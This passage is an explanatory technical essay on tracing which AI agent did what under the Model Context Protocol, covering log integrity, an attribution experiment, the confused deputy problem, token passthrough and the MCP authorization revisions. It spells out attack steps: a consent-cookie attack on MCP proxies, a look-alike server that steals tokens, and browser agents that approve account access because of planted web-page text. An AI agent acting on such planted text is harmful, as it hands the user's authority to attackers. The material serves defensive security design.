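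The join is also only as reliable as the logs. One of the six candidates, files-mcp, wrote one of the three logs, and its operator could have altered an entry after the deletion. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such changes in four levels, from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that allow only additions, logs in which each entry depends mathematically on the one before, and digitally signed records. A signature shows that nobody changed an entry after signing, but the entry could already have been false when files-mcp wrote it.

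Strong records of this kind can be quick to produce. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Its records identify the program that made the call and its session, but not the full chain of agents that led to the call. In Alice's case, a signed record of cleanup-agent's call would still need a link to the orchestrator's instruction.

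### A test with and without links between agents

One experiment has measured how much such links help. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) built 975 pairs of tasks for groups of 3 to 11 agents in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair are the same except that in one, a legitimate participant does something misleading, such as advertising a service it should not provide. The researchers ran all the pairs with three language models, for a total of 5,850 runs.

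The agents communicated through three protocols. In Agent2Agent (A2A), one agent sends tasks directly to another. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents in different organisations find and authenticate each other without a central authority. The Bot Coordination Service (BCS) routes everything through a central service. Ant Group, where several of the study's authors work, developed BCS.

For each run in which the misleading act caused harm, the researchers prepared two sets of evidence. One contained only the records that the protocol software exposed. The other added links showing who selected which agent, who actually received a message, which agent used it and what changed as a result. A language model then read each set and named the agent or agents responsible, without seeing the correct answer.

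The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the named agents that were responsible) with recall (the share of the responsible agents that the model named). If one agent was responsible and the model named both it and an innocent agent, precision would be 50%, recall 100% and F1 about 67%. The results cover 15 cases, which pair each of the three protocols with five kinds of misleading behaviour, concerning an agent's identity, its abilities, the route of a message, the authority of its content and the reuse of old information. The overall score is a macro-average, which gives each case equal weight.

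| Protocol | F1 from the protocol's own records | F1 with links between agents |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| All 15 cases | 29.7% | 95.5% |

The ANP result is the closest thing to a measurement of the attribution gap. ANP's records show that agents authenticated each other and whether each call succeeded, but not which agent then used the result or what happened because of it. The model never identified the culprit from these records. BCS did better because its central service records group membership and routing. Its score for misleading identities was still only 11.1%, since the records tie an agent to a session but show less clearly how it was chosen for its role.

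In one finance task, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. Another agent, RouteAdvisor, suggested a different address for the compliance check. The coordinator treated the suggestion as an instruction and sent its request there, and the payment's status changed from "pending review" to "approved". The A2A records contained the messages and the final approval but did not connect the unauthorised address with RouteAdvisor's suggestion. The added links made that connection, much as the parent numbers in Alice's trace connect a deletion with an instruction.

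The 95.5% is probably close to a best case. The researchers chose the extra records for this purpose and knew which agent was responsible in every run. The tasks were also mostly sequential, so the test provides little evidence about simultaneous calls like the two deletions of "budget".

Each agent in the experiment had its own credentials, so the study did not test shared or forwarded tokens. It also excluded stolen or compromised credentials and agents that conspire. The study therefore supports the claim that links between steps matter even when every agent has its own identity. It does not show how much attribution suffers when four agents use one token, or whether the added links would make up for that. The links might do so if the software running the agents recorded each sub-agent separately, but they would not reach the file store's log unless someone passed them on.

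### When part of the record is missing

If the orchestrator's trace is gone, an investigator may still have text that the agents produced. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's writing by slightly changing how the language model picks its words. Each agent has its own secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a text, even after someone has removed the names.

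In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, measured in language-model tokens (word fragments, not access tokens). With all identifying labels removed, it identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The other methods scored well below that, so the measure probably requires more than naming one agent correctly, but the method's result is still far too weak to assign blame.

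The method would hardly help Alice. It needs the signal to be in place before the agents write anything, and a deletion leaves no text except a file name. It also identifies who wrote each passage but not which agent instructed which. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery is no substitute for good logging.

Chocron and colleagues propose looking for the missing evidence at the company that hosts the language model. Its logs typically link each call to the model with a customer account, but a victim of an agent's actions cannot identify the right call among so many. In their method, an authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase or code where the agent will read it, notes the time and asks the company to search its logs for it. If the file store's operator saw an unknown agent reading files under Alice's name, it could ask an investigator to add a file containing an unusual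 reference number. A match in the logs would reveal the account and session behind the agent. The session might distinguish the sub-agents if each ran in a separate one. The method works only while the agent is still active, so it could not trace a deletion that had already happened. It also cannot trace agents whose models run on their operator's own computers.

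## What is the confused deputy problem, and how does it relate to token passthrough?

The confused deputy problem arises when someone gets a program to use its own authority for a result that person is not entitled to. The problem is about permission, whereas in most of the examples so far, Alice's token permitted the deletion and the difficulty was finding out which program had carried it out. The MCP security guidance applies the term both to an attack that skips the user's consent screen and to token passthrough, but passthrough fits the original meaning only in some cases.

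### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Around 1977, the company kept its compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Hardy and his colleagues gave the compiler a permission called "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

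The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no permission to write to (SYSX)BILL, but the compiler did. The compiler used its own permission to write to the file the user named, and no part of the system checked whether that permission was meant for that file.

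Hardy considers several repairs and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse all of SYSX either, since users with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A check for the name (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received the license, which made the code unsafe even though none of it had changed.

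To fix this, they added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing for each file whether to use its own authority or that of the user who had started it. A request to open (SYSX)BILL with the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But the fix did not generalise well, because some programs soon needed more than two authorities and the system also protected things other than files.

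### Capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy preferred a different solution, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output file. A user without a capability for (SYSX)BILL could not supply it as the output file, and the compiler would not need file names.

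Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term ambient authority for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. In Unix, a program asks for a file by name, and the system grants or refuses the request without the program choosing which credential to present. Miller and colleagues compare this to a door that opens by itself when the right person walks up to it. Hardy's compiler could not tell the operating system which of its two permissions it meant to use.

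With separate keys, the compiler could use its own key for its records and the user's key for the debugging output. But Miller and colleagues point out that a program that tries every key until one works can still become a confused deputy. The program has to keep track of what each key is for, which is easier when the key arrives with the request.

Capabilities do not stop every attack of this kind either. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), give a formal test for a program that an attacker might try to misuse. The program passes if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot affect the final value there or could have written that value directly. In their model, capabilities block attacks in which the attacker names the target, as the user did with (SYSX)BILL, but not attacks in which the deputy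 already holds the capability and the attacker only influences what it writes. For example, a web server with legitimate access to a database might write an attacker's text into it.

As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking. The system labels each value according to the least trusted party that influenced it, and blocks any attempt to write a value with a low label to a protected location. Full tracking also covers indirect influence, such as an attacker's input determining which branch of a program runs. It prevents all confused deputy attacks in their model but requires more computation. Some influence is legitimate. For example, a user who submits a longer program may owe a larger bill, so developers can exempt the code that calculates the bill.

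### Acting with the user's authority

Hardy's system call let the compiler act with the user's permissions, and this remains a standard remedy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to an agent that receives the request "show me all employee salaries". The employee who asks has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work. If the agent runs the query with its own access, it is a confused deputy. It should run the query with the employee's permissions, so that the query fails.

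The Model Context Protocol guidance lists token passthrough as a possible cause of a confused deputy, even though passthrough looks like the remedy described above. When files-mcp forwards Alice's token, the file store uses only her permissions to decide what to allow.

A formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a preprint on how authority passes between programs, helps to separate the cases. A confused deputy exists when a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r), meaning a right r over an object o, meet four conditions:

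1. The user lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
2. The deputy has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, the deputy exercises the privilege.

If Alice asks to delete her own draft and files-mcp forwards her token, the first condition isn't met, because Alice is allowed to delete the draft. So there is no confused deputy, although files-mcp is still missing from the file store's log.

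The remedy works less well with access tokens because a token is not a capability for one file. A capability for Q3-draft would both identify the draft and permit its deletion. Alice's token permits reading and deleting throughout her account, and the tool call supplies the file's name separately, as an argument. Miller and colleagues consider confused deputies likely when names and permissions take separate paths through a system. In the earlier example, a bug shortened "Q3-draft-copy" to "Q3-draft", and the token permitted deleting the original because it covered both files. If files-mcp had held only a capability for the copy, it could not have deleted the original.

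A bearer token also spreads more easily than a capability in the object-capability systems that Miller and colleagues describe. In those systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has access to, which limits where the capability can end up. They contrast this with a model that treats capabilities as keys that a holder can copy and give to anyone. Bearer tokens are closer to these keys. *Proof-of-Continuity* points out that possessing a token does not by itself tie its use to the request that brought it. Until Alice's token expires, files-mcp could therefore read her payroll file without any request from her. If a second service accepts the same token, files-mcp could act there too.

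Hardy's repair also relied on the operating system having a record of who had started the compiler. The file store has no such record and infers the requester from the token. Forwarding the token is equivalent to acting with the requester's authority only if the request came from Alice and the token was meant for this service.

### A proxy with one client ID

The guidance uses the heading "confused deputy problem" only for an attack on MCP proxy servers, and this attack does not involve token passthrough. An MCP proxy server offers tools to MCP clients and calls another company's API to carry out the work. Suppose a software vendor runs a proxy called files-mcp, and the file store belongs to another company with its own authorization server. Files-mcp is a single OAuth client of that authorization server, with one fixed client ID whichever assistant is calling. It issues its own tokens to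 the assistants that connect to it.

The attack is possible when all four of these conditions hold:

- Files-mcp uses one fixed client ID at the file store's authorization server.
- MCP clients can register themselves with files-mcp, which gives each its own client ID.
- After a user's first approval, the file store's authorization server stores a consent cookie, a small record in the user's browser, and uses it to skip the consent screen next time.
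- Files-mcp does not ask the user to approve each new client before it sends the browser on to that authorization server.

In Alice's case, the sequence in the Model Context Protocol guidance would be as follows:

1. Alice connects desk-assistant through files-mcp and approves access to her files. Her browser now has a consent cookie for the client ID of files-mcp.
2. An attacker registers a new client with files-mcp and gives the attacker's own web address as its redirect URI, the address to which files-mcp will send the result of a login.
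3. The attacker sends Alice a link that starts an authorization request for the new client.
4. Alice clicks the link. Her browser reaches the file store's authorization server with the client ID of files-mcp and the consent cookie.
5. The authorization server finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a short-lived code to files-mcp by way of the browser. Files-mcp trades it for a token to Alice's files.
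6. Files-mcp creates a code of its own for the new client and redirects the browser to the attacker's address, which delivers the code to the attacker.
7. The attacker trades this code for a files-mcp token and can now use Alice's files through files-mcp.

Alice approved desk-assistant, but the attacker chose which client would benefit from that approval. Files-mcp combined Alice's approval with the attacker's choice, much as the compiler combined its own permission with a user's file name. The cookie could not prevent this because it recorded only that Alice had approved files-mcp, not which client she had approved.

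Files-mcp never forwards a token unchanged. It obtains one token for the file store and issues a different one to the client. A server can therefore comply with the ban on passthrough and still be vulnerable to this attack.

The remedy is to require consent for each client. Before files-mcp sends Alice's browser to the file store's authorization server, it must check whether she has approved this particular client ID. If she hasn't, it must show its own consent page with the client's name, the permissions it wants and the redirect URI. It must store her decision under that client ID, because a general record of consent would recreate the original weakness. It must also check that the redirect URI in each request exactly matches the registered one.

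Files-mcp must also create a random, single-use value called `state`, which ties Alice's approval to her browser's return from the file store's authorization server. It must set the cookie containing this value only after she approves. If it sets the cookie earlier, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the consent page.

The Model Context Protocol guidance of November 2025 already covered the attack. The protocol's July 2026 specification requires proxies with a fixed client ID to get consent for each dynamically registered client. It also deprecates dynamic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

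A consent page helps only if Alice can tell when she doesn't know the client. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) lists nine types of flaw, including one that lets an attacker's program claim the identity of a familiar application, so that the consent page misleads the user. The redirect URI is then probably a better clue than the claimed identity, because it has to lead somewhere the attacker can collect the code.

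### A service that trusts a forwarded token

When the guidance connects passthrough with confused deputies, the downstream service is the confused party. It may trust a forwarded token as if the MCP server had obtained it, or treat the token as already checked by another service.

Suppose Alice also uses a calendar app, which holds a token whose audience is example-calendar and whose only scope is "write". The app's operator sends this token to files-mcp with a request to delete Q3-draft, and files-mcp forwards both without checking the token. The file store's developers assumed that files-mcp checks audiences, so the file store skips that check for requests from files-mcp's address. It verifies the signature, finds Alice's name and a scope it accepts, and deletes the draft.

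All four conditions of the formal definition hold here. The calendar app had no right to Alice's files, the file store had the power to delete them, and it deleted them because of the app's request. An audience check at either files-mcp or the file store would have stopped the deletion. A more specific scope, such as "calendar.write", would also have stopped it if the file store rejected scopes meant for other services.

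The harm therefore requires both a forwarded token and a mistaken assumption by the service that receives it. The guidance rightly says only that forwarding can "potentially" cause the problem. For example, if the authorization server issued the token for the file store and Alice sent the request, forwarding the token gives nobody new access.

An agent misled by text it reads is a third kind of confused deputy. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies browser agents that approve another program's access to a user's account because of text on a web page, even though the user's task never mentioned that access. The agent uses the user's authority to act on the page's text. Requiring consent for each client offers little protection if the agent itself clicks the approval button. Surapani and colleagues also treat such planted instructions as a variant of the confused deputy problem.

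### Wrong permission and wrong record

Surapani and colleagues list confused-deputy failures and audit failures as separate threats. The same distinction applies to passthrough, where authorization and attribution can each fail without the other. Authorization fails when a service carries out an action that the requester had no right to, and attribution fails when the records identify the wrong party or omit one that an investigator needs.

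| | The record identifies the right parties | The record identifies a wrong party |
|---|---|---|
| The requester had the right | Alice asks for Q3-draft to be deleted. Files-mcp obtains a separate token, and the file store logs Alice and files-mcp. | Alice makes the same request. Files-mcp forwards her token, and the file store's entry points to desk-assistant as the caller. |
| The requester did not have the right | An employee asks an agent for all salaries. The agent uses its own access, and the log identifies both the employee and the agent. | An attacker obtains access through the consent cookie and reads Alice's files. The file store logs the reading under Alice's name. |

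Passthrough usually causes an authorised action to be recorded against the wrong party. Tighter permissions would not correct that record, because every permission check was already correct. In the salary case, by contrast, the log is accurate and would help the company find the leak, but only a permission check could have prevented it.

Hardy's case was an authorization failure. He does not describe Tymshare's logs, but a log that recorded only which program wrote to each file would have identified the compiler and not the user. With token passthrough, the log identifies the user but not the calling program. A server that forwards the user's token instead of using its own authority can therefore fix the authorization problem but lose the record of which program made the request. Delegation tokens identify both parties, so in principle they avoid this trade-off.

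*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 MCP servers for token passthrough and for ambient authority, which in this study means that a server grants itself too broad a scope. The scanner flagged 225 servers for one or the other and none for both, and the paper concludes that the two are disjoint failure modes.

The counts are too small to conclude much from the absence of servers flagged for both faults. The study estimates that 79% of its passthrough flags were correct and that 0.54% of servers actually had the fault, which implies about 98 passthrough flags and leaves about 127 for ambient authority. If the two faults were unrelated, we would expect about 98 × 127 / 14,353, or 0.9, servers to be flagged for both by chance, so finding none is unsurprising. The case for treating the faults as distinct rests on how they work, since ambient authority adds the server's own permissions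 and passthrough reuses the caller's.

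## What did the MCP authorization revisions of 2025 require?

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol publish its specification in dated revisions. The revision of 18 June 2025 was the first to forbid token passthrough, and the revisions of November 2025 and July 2026 kept the ban. In the specification, MUST and MUST NOT mark absolute requirements and prohibitions, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT allow exceptions for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

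### From no rules to a ban

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, a post by an AWS engineer and Anthropic's head of technical training, users at first downloaded MCP servers and ran them on their own machines. The MCP specification of 5 November 2024 describes authentication and authorization as "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Clients and servers could agree on their own methods, so a server that forwarded Alice's token did not violate the specification.

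According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the revision of 26 March 2025 added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. Under this revision, servers MUST validate access tokens in the general way that OAuth 2.1 describes. The revision contains no explicit audience check, no parameter for naming the server that a token is meant for, and no mention of forwarding a token to another service.

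They describe one way to avoid passthrough, in which files-mcp acts as a proxy. It keeps the file-store token, issues the assistant a separate token and maintains a secure mapping between the two. However, this arrangement was optional (a MAY), and no rule explicitly barred a server from accepting file-store tokens from its clients and passing them on.

Under the March revision, clients looked for the login and token addresses at the MCP server's own domain, and the main example treated the MCP server and the authorization server as one program. On the day the June revision came out, Parecki (2025), director of identity standards at the login company Okta, wrote that MCP servers no longer issue tokens or authenticate users, and that a dedicated authorization server does both. The two roles may still share a host. The stated aim of a proposal in the Model Context Protocol repository to make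 outside identity providers the default is to make it simpler for developers to protect their servers with OAuth.

According to its changelog, the June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol classifies MCP servers as OAuth resource servers and adds a metadata document that clients use to find the right authorization server. It also requires clients to use Campbell and colleagues' resource indicators when they request tokens, and it adds a page of security best practices.

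The June 2025 Model Context Protocol authorization text bans token passthrough in two places. Servers must accept only tokens meant for them and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". A later passage on calls to other services sets a broader rule, that the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". Both rules forbid files-mcp to forward Alice's token if its audience is the file store, but only the second does if the token was properly issued for files-mcp.

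The June changelog has no entry on passthrough. Its closest entry covers clarified security considerations and the new best-practices page. A reader relying on changelogs could miss the ban, or date it to November, when the maintainers updated the same page. Accounts of the framework as a whole also differ. Houlé, in *Announcing OAuth 2.1 support in the Grafbase MCP server*, treats the November 2024 specification as the version before June's, omitting the March revision.

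The Model Context Protocol draft already forbade token passthrough when the maintainers added a section explaining its risks. That change is undated, but the draft at that stage only recommended resource indicators, and only where the authorization server supported them. The June revision required clients to use them, so the change was almost certainly made before it. The ban therefore entered the draft between March and June 2025.

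### November 2025 and July 2026

The revision of 25 November 2025 left the two prohibitions unchanged but corrected a neighbouring sentence. The June text required *authorization servers* to accept only tokens valid for their own resources, which made little sense because authorization servers issue access tokens and other services accept them. The November text applies the requirement to MCP servers instead. The error probably had little effect, because other sentences in the June text already required MCP servers to check a token's audience.

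Most of the authorization changes listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for November concern how programs find and identify each other. Clients gained a second way to discover an authorization server's settings, and servers gained a way to request more permissions as needed. The revision also recommended using the URL of a document describing the client as its ID, instead of open registration.

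Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (January 2026) still described the June revision as more widely implemented than the newer one. For passthrough, it makes no difference which revision a server follows.

The Model Context Protocol security text of 28 July 2026 repeats the ban on token passthrough, the audience check and the duty to send the `resource` parameter. The changelog for that revision has no entry on passthrough. The revision's main authorization changes protect the assistant from confusing one authorization server with another. An attacker who controls one of the assistant's authorization servers may try to get the assistant to send that server a login code issued by an honest one. Authorization servers should now include their name with each code, and the assistant MUST compare that name, if present, with the one it recorded earlier before trading the code for a token.

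The maintainers' new policy gives deprecated features at least twelve months before removal. They deprecated open registration in July, so it could keep adding anonymous client IDs to logs until July 2027 or later.

| Revision | Authorization framework | Audience check by the server | `resource` parameter | Forwarding the client's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | No rule | None | No rule |
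| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 | No explicit rule | None | No rule |
| June 2025 | OAuth 2.1, server as resource server | MUST | MUST for clients | MUST NOT |
| November 2025 | Same, with new discovery and client IDs | MUST | MUST for clients | MUST NOT |
| July 2026 | Same, with a check on the issuer's name | MUST | MUST for clients | MUST NOT |

### Why the maintainers required resource indicators

The June changelog gives the reason in its entry for pull request 734: "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". Den Delimarsky, whom Parecki thanks for his part in the revision, explains the attack in den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*. A customer looking for a way to book hotels finds a blog post with the address of an MCP server. The address looks like that of a real travel service, but a capital I has replaced the letter l. The attack then runs as follows:

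1. The customer pastes the address into an MCP client, which asks the false server for its metadata.
2. The false server returns a copy of the real server's metadata, which points to the real authorization server.
3. The client sends the customer to that authorization server. The login page is genuine, and the customer approves.
4. The client receives a token and hands it to the false server.
5. The false server uses the token to read the customer's data at the real service.

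With resource indicators, the client includes the address of the server it is connecting to in its request to the authorization server. The client derives this address from the one the customer entered, so the false server cannot replace it with the real server's address. The authorization server can show the address to the customer or refuse the request. If the customer approves anyway, the token lists the false server as its audience, and the real service will reject it.

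The changelog's short reason is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the false server may still obtain a token, but one that other services should refuse. The protection also requires the authorization server to put the address into the token and the real service to check it.

This attack requires a malicious MCP server, whereas token passthrough often occurs in a legitimate server whose developer chose the simplest implementation. A resource indicator alone does not prevent passthrough, because files-mcp can still forward a token that correctly names it as the intended recipient.

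### Why they banned passthrough

The draft section on passthrough gives its reasons in four groups, and the Model Context Protocol guidance of November 2025 keeps the same headings.

- **Security controls.** Files-mcp might refuse to delete anything in a folder under legal hold. A client that can get a token for the file store could call the file store directly and skip that check.
- **Accountability and audit trail.** Neither the MCP server nor the downstream service can reliably tell who called it, as the worked example showed.
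- **Trust boundaries.** The file store may assume that requests under a given client ID behave in a certain way, and a forwarded token makes that assumption false. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others.
- **Future changes.** A server that only forwards requests today may need controls of its own later, which are easier to add if it already has separate tokens.

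The list is unranked, but three of its four groups are about security or engineering. A developer could satisfy all three and still keep logs that are no use to an investigator.

The maintainers revised some of these arguments. An earlier draft of the Model Context Protocol said that forwarding tokens could enable privilege escalation, movement between connected systems and replay attacks. They replaced this with the more cautious statement that forwarding can "potentially" cause a confused deputy problem. They had also warned that a malicious user could craft a token with elevated privileges and send it through the server, but a file store that verifies signatures would reject such a token. In the later guidance, the attacker has a stolen token, which carries a valid signature.

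The audit argument became less specific. In the draft, the file store's logs show client IDs that might not match the MCP server forwarding the tokens, as in the 14:02 entry. The later wording is "a different source with a different identity", which is harder to connect to a log field. "A different source" is also inaccurate for a log that records network addresses, since the forwarded request comes from files-mcp's address.

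### One compliant connection

Suppose Alice's assistant connects to files-mcp for the first time, and the file store belongs to another company with its own authorization server. The sequence below follows the November version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). The values are illustrative, and the addresses leave out the https prefix that real ones need.

**The refusal.** The assistant sends a request without a token. Files-mcp refuses it and tells the assistant where to find its metadata and which permissions it needs:

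```
401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="files-mcp.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="files.read files.delete"
```

Since November 2025, a server may leave the metadata address out of this header. If it does, the assistant looks for the metadata at two standard locations on the server's domain.

**The metadata.** The assistant fetches the document, whose format comes from another IETF standard, *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (RFC 9728):

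```
{
  "resource": "files-mcp.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["login.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["files.read", "files.delete"]
}
```

If the document lists several authorization servers, the client chooses one. The assistant then fetches login.example's metadata to learn where to send Alice and where to request tokens. It also checks that login.example supports Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), a protection against stolen login codes, and MUST stop if the server does not.

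**The authorization request.** The assistant opens Alice's browser at login.example with these values:

```
response_type=code
client_id=desk-assistant.example/client.json
redirect_uri=127.0.0.1:3000/callback
scope=files.read files.delete
resource=files-mcp.example/mcp
state=k3v9
code_challenge=(hash of a secret that the assistant has just made up)
code_challenge_method=S256
```

The `resource` line names the server the assistant is requesting a token for. The client ID is now the address of a document instead of the short name desk-assistant used in earlier examples. Login.example fetches the document, checks that it contains the client ID and redirect address from the request, and shows Alice the program's name on the consent page.

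These checks do not prove that desk-assistant sent the request. The redirect address points to Alice's own computer, where another program could use the same client ID and wait for the code on a local port. Alice would still see desk-assistant's name, and so would anyone who later read the log. The Model Context Protocol text acknowledges that this is hard to detect. It requires authorization servers to display the redirect host and advises an extra warning when the address is local.

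**The token.** Alice approves, and login.example sends a code to the assistant through her browser. The assistant trades the code for a token. In this second request, it MUST repeat the `resource` value, and it also sends the secret behind the hash, so that a program that had only intercepted the code could not use it. The token decodes to:

```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "files-mcp.example/mcp",
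  "client_id": "desk-assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "files.read files.delete",
  "iat": 1791381600,
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "jti": "91b6e4d2"
}
```

The assistant attaches the token to each request in the authorization header and MUST NOT put it in the web address. Files-mcp verifies the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, finds its own address in `aud` and accepts the call. It would reject the token from the passthrough example with another 401, because that token's audience is the file store. A valid token without the delete permission would get a 403, and the assistant could then ask Alice for the missing permission.

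**The second token.** To delete the draft, files-mcp needs a credential that the file store accepts. Here the November text requires "a separate token, issued by the upstream authorization server". Files-mcp is now the client, and its token might read:

```
{
  "iss": "login.filestore.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "api.filestore.example",
  "client_id": "files-mcp",
  "scope": "files.delete"
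}
```

The specification requires only that this token be separate and come from a specified issuer. It does not prescribe how files-mcp gets the token or whose name goes in the subject field.

### Duties of each party

Four parties took part in this connection, and MCP has rules for three of them.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| MCP client (desk-assistant) | MUST send `resource` in both requests. MUST NOT send the MCP server tokens from any authorization server but that server's own. |
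| MCP server (files-mcp) | MUST publish metadata naming its authorization server. MUST check that each token was issued for it. MUST NOT forward the client's token. |
| Authorization server (login.example) | MUST implement OAuth 2.1 and publish its own metadata. SHOULD issue short-lived tokens. |
| Downstream service (the file store) | None under MCP. |

Clients must send an MCP server only tokens issued by "the MCP server's authorization server", but this rule allows tokens meant for other services that use the same authorization server. If Alice's employer uses one authorization server for both files-mcp and the file store, the assistant could send files-mcp a token for the file store without breaking the rule, so files-mcp has to check the token's audience to catch the mistake.

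MCP places no requirements on the file store, although the file store could stop some passthrough by checking each token's audience. Bertocci's rules for JWT access tokens require that check, but MCP cannot impose it on every company with an API.

The MCP rules do not require the authorization server to honour the `resource` parameter. Clients MUST send it whether or not the server supports it, but the rules describe the benefits as available "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". *RFC 8707*, the IETF standard by Campbell and colleagues, only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers restrict the token to the requested service, so the whole arrangement depends on a step they may skip.

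### If the authorization server ignores the parameter

Karl McGuinness points out in *Phishing/Audience Mix-Up Mitigation for Resources* that an authorization server that does not support resource indicators silently ignores the parameter and issues a token for its default audience. The assistant cannot notice this because, as a client, it is not supposed to read its access tokens. For this reason, Delimarsky calls the protection "best-effort" on den.dev. He says the MCP steering committee was in talks with major identity providers, including Okta and AWS, about supporting resource indicators.

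The problem was still open in March 2026. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft proposal, describes a client that learns a server's address only when it connects and may wrongly assume that its token is valid there. As the title suggests, the proposed remedy is for the authorization server to confirm the resource in its reply. The IETF draft also lists what an authorization server may do with the parameter at present. For Alice's assistant, the main possibilities are these:

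| What login.example does with the request | Resulting token | At files-mcp, if it follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Honours it | Audience is files-mcp | Accepted |
| Ignores it and uses a default | Audience is, say, "company-apis" | Rejected, unless files-mcp can establish that this value includes it |
| Ignores it and sets no restriction | Valid for no service in particular | Rejected, unless files-mcp can verify in some other way that the token is meant for it |
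| Rejects it with the error `invalid_target` | None | No connection |

In the second and third rows, strict checking prevents Alice from using the tool at all. The operator of files-mcp can change the authorization server's settings or switch to one that supports resource indicators. The operator can also configure files-mcp to treat "company-apis" as its own name, but if the file store does the same, neither service's audience check can detect a forwarded token.

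The rule against passing on the client's token is then the only protection against passthrough. The look-alike attack also becomes possible again, because a token stolen by a false server would work at every service that accepts "company-apis".

### What the rules leave out

Authorization is OPTIONAL in every MCP revision of 2025, so a server that requires no token complies with the specification. A server that supports authorization and communicates over HTTP SHOULD follow the MCP authorization framework. The June 2025 base text of MCP also still allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own methods. The ban on passthrough is therefore strict for a server that adopts the framework, but a company with its own login scheme can claim that the ban does not apply.

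Local servers that use standard input and output SHOULD NOT follow the framework and should instead take their credentials from the environment. If files-mcp runs this way with a long-lived key, it receives no client token to pass through, and the file store will log the account the key belongs to.

Remote servers are similarly free to choose how they authenticate to downstream services. AWS tells companies whose services still use API keys that the OAuth requirements apply only to the "front door" of the MCP server. Behind it, the server can convert the token into whatever credential the company's systems expect. If that credential is a single key shared by all users, files-mcp has not forwarded Alice's token, but the file store's log will identify neither her nor the assistant.

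The three authorization texts of 2025 also contain no rule on what a server should log. Files-mcp must validate the token, so it has Alice's name and the assistant's client ID, but it may discard both once the check is complete. The design did not cover longer delegation chains either. Writing about the June revision, AWS's McAdams and Anthropic's Schoppik list consistent audit trails across several agents among future needs, and expect them to require new OAuth profiles.

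## Do audience-bound tokens put the agent back in the log?

Audience-bound tokens only partly solve the problem. An audience claim limits where a token works, but it does not identify the program presenting the token. If files-mcp follows the MCP rules and obtains its own token for the file store, the file store's log will identify files-mcp. It might still omit desk-assistant, which called the tool, and the sub-agent that decided to delete the draft.

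### Which part of the rule changes the log

A precise audience does not by itself correct the log. In the passthrough example, the token had the precise audience `example-files`, but the file store still logged `client_id=desk-assistant`. If files-mcp instead obtains its own token and the authorization server gives it the vague audience `company-apis`, a file store that accepts this value logs `sub=alice client_id=files-mcp`, as it would with a precise audience.

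The log entry therefore depends on which program obtained the token. The audience affects the log indirectly. If every service accepts only tokens issued for it alone, forwarding fails, and files-mcp has to obtain its own token.

A correct audience proves that the authorization server issued the token for this service, but not which program is presenting it. An ordinary token also has only one client ID field, so without an actor claim it can identify at most one program, however many took part.

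### The same deletion in five configurations

In each configuration below, the assistant sends files-mcp a request to delete Q3-draft, and the file store logs every identity field it receives. The log lines are illustrative.

If files-mcp obtains a separate token for the file store, the entry is the one from the earlier comparison:

```
14:02:08 delete Q3-draft sub=alice client_id=files-mcp jti=c25e1b08 ip=198.51.100.7 ua=files-mcp/1.4
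```

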